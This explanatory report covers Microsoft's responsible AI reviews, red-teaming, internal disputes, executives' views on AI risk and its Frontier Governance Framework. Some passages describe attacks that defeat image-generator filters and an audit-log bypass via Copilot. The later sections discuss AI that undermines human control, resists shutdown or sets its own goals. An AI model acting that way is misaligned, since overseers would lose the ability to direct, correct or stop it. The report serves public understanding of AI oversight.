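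Microsoft released Cowork in late March 2026 through its Frontier program, which gives customers early access, and made it generally available in June. In between, the company collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked in practice. Bing Chat also began as a limited preview. A staged release helps only if the company acts on what early users report, and the India test suggests that Microsoft did not do so in 2022.

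The review of Copilot Health, which lets people use a chatbot with their health records and data from wearable devices, involved more outsiders. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated it before launch. One risk was that users would leave out important facts, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain, so the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

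### The complaint about Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on Copilot Designer, tested the image generator on his own initiative and disputed the outcome of its review. In a March 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, he wrote that he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. He said the prompt "car accident" alone could produce a sexually objectified image of a woman. He also asked Microsoft to add warnings and change the Android app's age rating to one for mature audiences.

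Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies and had internal channels for reporting safety problems. This did not answer Jones's main complaint that he had already reported the problem internally and the product was still available. His tests do not show how common such images were, but the prompt he described was harmless, so an ordinary user could have received the same result without trying to get around the safeguards.

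Microsoft says its reviewers looked for this kind of failure in its later image models. They first tested MAI-Image-1, launched in fall 2025, without safeguards and found that hostile prompts could produce some harmful pictures. They then added filters, tried prompts designed to defeat them, and ran a public benchmark. A separate child-safety check showed that the model might draw children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some innocent pictures.

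For MAI-Image-2, released in spring 2026, reviewers also looked at more than 2,000 generated images by hand. They found very few that were potentially harmful, and all of those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. This account is more detailed than the one of Cowork, but it still comes entirely from Microsoft, which wanted to release the model.

### Nearly 2,500 reviews in a year

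Few products receive this much attention. In 2024, teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for pre-release review, or about five per working day. From July 2025 to June 2026, they submitted nearly 2,500, or almost ten per working day, and about 30% of these involved AI agents.

Many cases are probably small. Microsoft counts features as well as whole products, and in 2024 it saw more teams wanting to replace the model behind an existing application, add images or audio, or support another language. These changes need a check because a new model can behave differently under the same safeguards, but they may not need months of testing.

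To handle the growing workload, Microsoft first helped teams prepare better. In 2024 it gave them standard tools and instructions, had Responsible AI Champs and other employees help them before they met the experts, and introduced an internal tool that keeps the requirements in one place. It has since automated part of the sorting. An employee answers a few factual questions about the planned release, and the system uses the answers to assign a risk level and the corresponding requirements. The aim is to let people without specialist knowledge identify the basic risks and to match the amount of work to the launch's risk.

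This makes sense if the questions identify the right cases, because experts could spend less time on routine changes and more on something like Cowork. But the first judgment now depends on a short form filled in by people who want to launch their product, and a wrong answer could lead to a less thorough review of a risky feature. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such errors, but it hasn't reported how many they find.

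Microsoft's AI Red Team, its in-house group of specialist attackers, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. That is about one for every 25 cases in the later review count, although the two figures cover different periods. Most releases therefore cannot have had a dedicated operation by the team. The other cases did not necessarily go untested, because one operation can cover a model that many products share, and product teams and outside firms also do their own testing.

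Some problems also remain after prelaunch reviews. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft 365 Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who did what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a second set of logs and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or harmed a customer. It also fixed the logging.

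In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot earned certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, after an independent assessment. The certificate covers how Microsoft manages the product's risks but does not show how thoroughly reviewers examined any particular release.

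## The 2023 layoff and what Microsoft's leaders say about AI risk

While Microsoft was preparing Bing Chat for release, it was also breaking up its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles. The team belonged to Microsoft's AI organization and was separate from ORA. ORA wrote rules for the whole company, and the ethics and society team worked out how to apply them to particular products. A former member recalled in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that colleagues would read ORA's principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team then showed them how, and wrote its own rules where none existed.

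One of the team's tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined and discussed the harm a product might do while they could still change the design. The team published the game as part of a larger "responsible innovation toolkit". The team's last major task was to look for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's technology into products across the company.

### From 30 people to none

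The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 a reorganization cut it to about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision in a meeting, according to audio obtained by Platformer. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after them, to customers "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, most of the team would move elsewhere in the organization.

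One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. He refused because "the pressures remain the same", but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. Product teams would do more of the work, and the central group would give up some of its responsibilities.

On March 6, 2023, a month after Bing Chat opened to its first users, the team's remaining members joined a video call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery and learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The cut was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

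The recording is unusually good evidence because Montgomery was explaining the decision to the people it affected, with no outside audience in mind. But it is one executive's description of what his superiors wanted, and neither Scott nor Nadella speaks on it. The recording also makes October 2022 look more important than March 2023, when only about seven jobs were left to cut and the specialists who had moved in the autumn were already working for other managers. They may have had more influence on a single product after the move, but they lost a group of colleagues whose shared job was to raise objections.

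### The Bing Image Creator memo

A 2022 memo gives some idea of the team's influence. Bing Image Creator used OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions, and Microsoft launched it in a few countries that October. During testing, the team found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". According to the memo, artists would probably complain and the public would side with them, and the risk to Microsoft's brand was serious enough to fix before any damage occurred.

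OpenAI had also changed its terms to give users full ownership of the images they created, which the team considered "ethically suspect" if the system was reproducing someone's work. Another of the team's concerns was that few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train a model on their pictures. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, on similar grounds, over the use of more than 12 million of its images.

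The team proposed several remedies, including blocking the names of living artists in prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without doing either. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff.

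Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft did not claim to have adopted the two remedies and the employees did not claim that nothing had changed. Without knowing what the company modified, it is hard to say whether the team won a major concession or a minor one. The team had no power to hold a launch, so its memo described harm to artists as a risk to Microsoft's brand, which executives had their own reasons to care about.

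### Microsoft's defense and its headcounts

Microsoft responded to news of the layoff by saying that over six years it had increased the number of people in ORA and the product teams who were accountable for applying its principles, and that its investment in the work was still rising. Platformer noted that three other groups at the company were still working on the issue.

In a May 2023 blog post, *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, Natasha Crampton wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. She confirmed that closing the team had affected seven people and said Microsoft had earlier moved other members into its user research and design groups. Microsoft wrote in its 2024 transparency report that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time.

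These figures are evidence against the charge that Microsoft was abandoning the field, but they are less useful for judging the employees' complaint, which was about one kind of work. The count of 350 includes lawyers, engineers, researchers and policy staff, and doesn't show how many of them worked with designers to imagine what could go wrong. It also depends on what Microsoft counts as a core part of someone's job. In its 2026 account of the program's people, Microsoft describes a "deepened" investment in staff who build systems for particular customers, but gives no figure for it.

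### What the leaders say about AI risk

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two Microsoft executives, Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott, signed it. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the startup Inflection AI and joined Microsoft in 2024, also signed. Brad Smith, Nadella and Crampton did not sign, which is only weak evidence that they disagreed.

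Scott signed the statement seven months after Montgomery described him as pressing for speed. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can fear much more powerful systems and still want to ship the current ones quickly. The statement also didn't commit its signatories to anything specific.

Horvitz told Fortune that spring that he would rather see more research, even faster research, than the six-month pause some scientists were demanding. But in June 2025 the Guardian reported that he had criticized a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which Microsoft and other companies were reportedly lobbying for. He argued that guidance and controls could help the field advance.

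**Smith** is associated with "safety brakes", a proposal he made in the May 2023 white paper *Governing AI*. Governments would identify AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a city's traffic, and require a way for people to slow or stop them, much as an elevator has an emergency brake. Operators would have to test the brakes regularly and run the systems in licensed data centers. The proposed law was about how people use AI, and it did not commit Microsoft to stop developing a dangerous model. That November, Smith told reporters that AI more powerful than people would take "years, if not many decades", though he thought it was already time to work on safety.

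Nadella said in September 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, must help humanity and remain "under human control". He also called for broader access to AI and for businesses to have more control over the models they use, according to *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026). Microsoft sells both, so these calls are little evidence of how he would trade safety against growth.

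**Crampton** writes about risk from a manager's point of view. In her foreword to the 2026 transparency report, she calls responsible AI "a continuous discipline" and says that the benefits of AI "are not a given". She mostly discusses present dangers there, including fraud against older people, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and poor performance in less common languages. That fits her job, since her office has to give product teams something they can act on this year.

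### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Suleyman, who cofounded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, has made the strongest statements. In November 2025 he announced that he would lead a new superintelligence team, with the goal of building what he called humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines this as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems built for particular problems, mostly within one domain, with limited autonomy. His main example is medicine, where he reports that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors.

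Suleyman argues for the limits because he considers the safety of AI that keeps improving itself an unsolved problem. Such a system would need containment, to keep it secure and under control, and alignment, to make it care enough about people not to harm them. Its developers would have to maintain both forever, and so would every other company and government that had one. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how this could work. He proposes building narrower systems first because they should be easier to contain.

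This is a reasonable argument for narrow systems but a weaker description of what Microsoft is building. Another of the essay's three examples is a companion for everyone that helps with learning, work and daily life, which covers more than one domain. In August 2026 Microsoft opened a public preview of MAI-Thinking-1, a model it describes as general-purpose. Suleyman also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster, which would put a cautious company at a disadvantage. His answer is coordination among companies and governments that does not yet exist.

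A month after the essay, Suleyman went further, telling Bloomberg (2025) that superintelligence as the industry understands it would outperform all humans combined at every task, and that it was "very uncertain" how anyone would contain and align it. In the same interview, as quoted by TelecomTalk, he said Microsoft would abandon any system that threatened to "run away from us". Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* calls the pledge unusually explicit. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, which Business & Finance carried in March 2026, he wrote that people must avoid "at all costs" systems that can endlessly improve and adapt their own purposes.

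By September 2026, Microsoft's AI chief was criticizing Anthropic by name. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused the company of taking the wrong path by giving its model Claude human traits, and warned that this training could make AI impossible to control. He also said that an AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets would amount to a new "silicon species", according to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his call for an "urgent public debate" about a possible "catastrophic threat to human civilization".

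*No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Suleyman's most recent remarks, from December 7, 2026. He expected models to exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028, much sooner than Smith suggested in 2023. He said that safety, alignment and containment were therefore "the only thing that matters". He also repeated his claim that AI cannot suffer because suffering requires a biological pain network, and argued that a model that considered its own feelings first would be far harder to control.

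He also said that Microsoft was deliberately two or three months behind the most advanced models because the cost of being at the frontier "is very high". That could easily refer to money, so the delay isn't necessarily a sign of restraint. A company following that closely will also face the same dangers within a few months.

Microsoft's policy on sensitive interactions already restricts humanlike chatbots, one of his concerns. The Frontier Governance Framework is the document to compare with his statements about the larger dangers.

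### How the Frontier Governance Framework works

Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers promised in May 2024 to manage the most severe risks of their models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) grew out of that promise. It covers dangers to national security and to the public on a large scale, and sets risk levels for three capabilities. The current version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), keeps those three and adds loss of control and harmful manipulation.

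Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with public benchmarks for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, on the theory that a model will show these before it can do anything catastrophic. It uses only benchmarks that are still difficult, meaning the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft runs the screening during and after the first phase of training, after later training, and before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months, because new tools or further training can make an existing model more capable.

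A model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to bring out everything it can do, for example by training it further on the dangerous task, connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. They should assume the resources a real attacker would have. They also consider factors outside the model, including how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and freely downloadable models. The assessment gives each capability a rating of low, medium, high or critical.

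| Capability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Some help to an expert with a known threat | Meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with moderate skill with a known one | Meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or a much easier path for a low-skilled person to a known one |
| Offensive cyberoperations | Partial automation of simple attacks such as phishing | Meaningful help to a low- or medium-skilled attacker with a highly disruptive attack | Help that lets a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert group defeat hardened targets |
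| Advanced autonomy | Tasks worth a few hours of human work, with some human correction | A range of tasks worth several days of work, or most coding at expert level | Full automation of AI research at a fraction of the human cost |
| Loss of control | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Models rated low or medium can go ahead under Microsoft's ordinary rules. A high or critical rating requires further review, tighter security and new safeguards. For a high-risk model, the security measures include encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), restricting access to them, and hiring attackers to try to steal them. Microsoft admits security for a critical model needs more work. Safeguards on use include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and releasing it first to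 a small group of trusted users.

The team then tests the model again, and every rating must come down to medium or low. If Microsoft finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it promises to pause development and deployment until its safeguards can address that risk. This written promise parallels Suleyman's pledge and includes a procedure.

The executive officers responsible for the AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the release can be secure and trustworthy. Microsoft does not name these officers, but Smith and Scott are the most likely candidates because they lead the Responsible AI Council. If they do decide, the executive whom Montgomery described as pushing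 for speed would help determine whether to pause.

### Where the framework falls short of the speeches

Microsoft's framework is least developed on loss of control, the danger Suleyman talks about most. Microsoft defines this as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. It defines harmful manipulation as the ability to distort people's beliefs or behavior strategically and at scale. For both, the company says only that it is researching how to test a model before release and how much risk to accept. Executives could still order a pause, since the promise covers any risk they identify, but they would have to do so without an agreed threshold for either danger.

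Microsoft also seems to have made the additions more because of legislation than because it changed its mind. In its change log, it links the 2026 revision to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in California and New York. In its transparency report, Microsoft says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". The definitions are still useful, because a regulator or employee can now ask what the company has done about them.

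Safeguards can lower the risk from a model that knows how to make a weapon, because the model can refuse to help. Autonomy is harder to restrict in this way because customers want AI agents that can work unsupervised for days, and a safeguard that brought the rating down to medium might remove their reason to buy one. If Suleyman's forecast for 2027 or 2028 is right, Microsoft's own models will soon reach the high level, and reviewers will have to decide which mitigations are acceptable. His rule that people must avoid endlessly self-improving systems "at all costs" is stricter than the framework, under which even a model that automates all AI research calls for further review and mitigation.

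Because Microsoft compares its models with other developers' models, it can also count a model as adding less risk if a competitor has already released something equally dangerous. This is sensible for any one decision, but if every company reasoned the same way, the acceptable level of danger would rise with each release.

The framework also applies mainly to models that Microsoft develops. Another company's model comes under the screening requirement if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Much of Copilot has run on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft reviews under its broader program instead.

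### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Microsoft accepts outside testers on terms it sets. Under the framework, qualified third parties evaluate some models directly and in other cases review tests Microsoft has run. Internal experts independent of the development team decide when to involve them. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. Its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute also let government evaluators examine its models.

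An outside tester might discover that a model helps with a cyberattack, while an auditor of the company would check whether Microsoft had followed its own procedure and whether executives had good grounds for approving the release. For these checks, the framework relies on internal audit, Board oversight and channels for employees to report concerns anonymously. Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*, a summary of the Bloomberg interview, lists independent audits among the things Suleyman called for, but the framework as revised two months later does not require one.

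Microsoft had an opportunity to make such a promise in September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nadella attended the White House lunch at which the chief executives agreed to it, but Microsoft did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). Amazon did not sign either. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a competitor, had drafted the one-page text, which contained no penalties and no timeline. A company could therefore have had reasons to stay out other than avoiding auditors.

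In November Microsoft (2026) launched an AI Transparency Initiative with organizations from several industries to help businesses reconstruct what an AI system did between receiving a request and acting on it, which they often cannot do. Better records would help a customer investigate an agent's mistake, but they would not give an outsider access to the decisions Microsoft's executives make before a launch.
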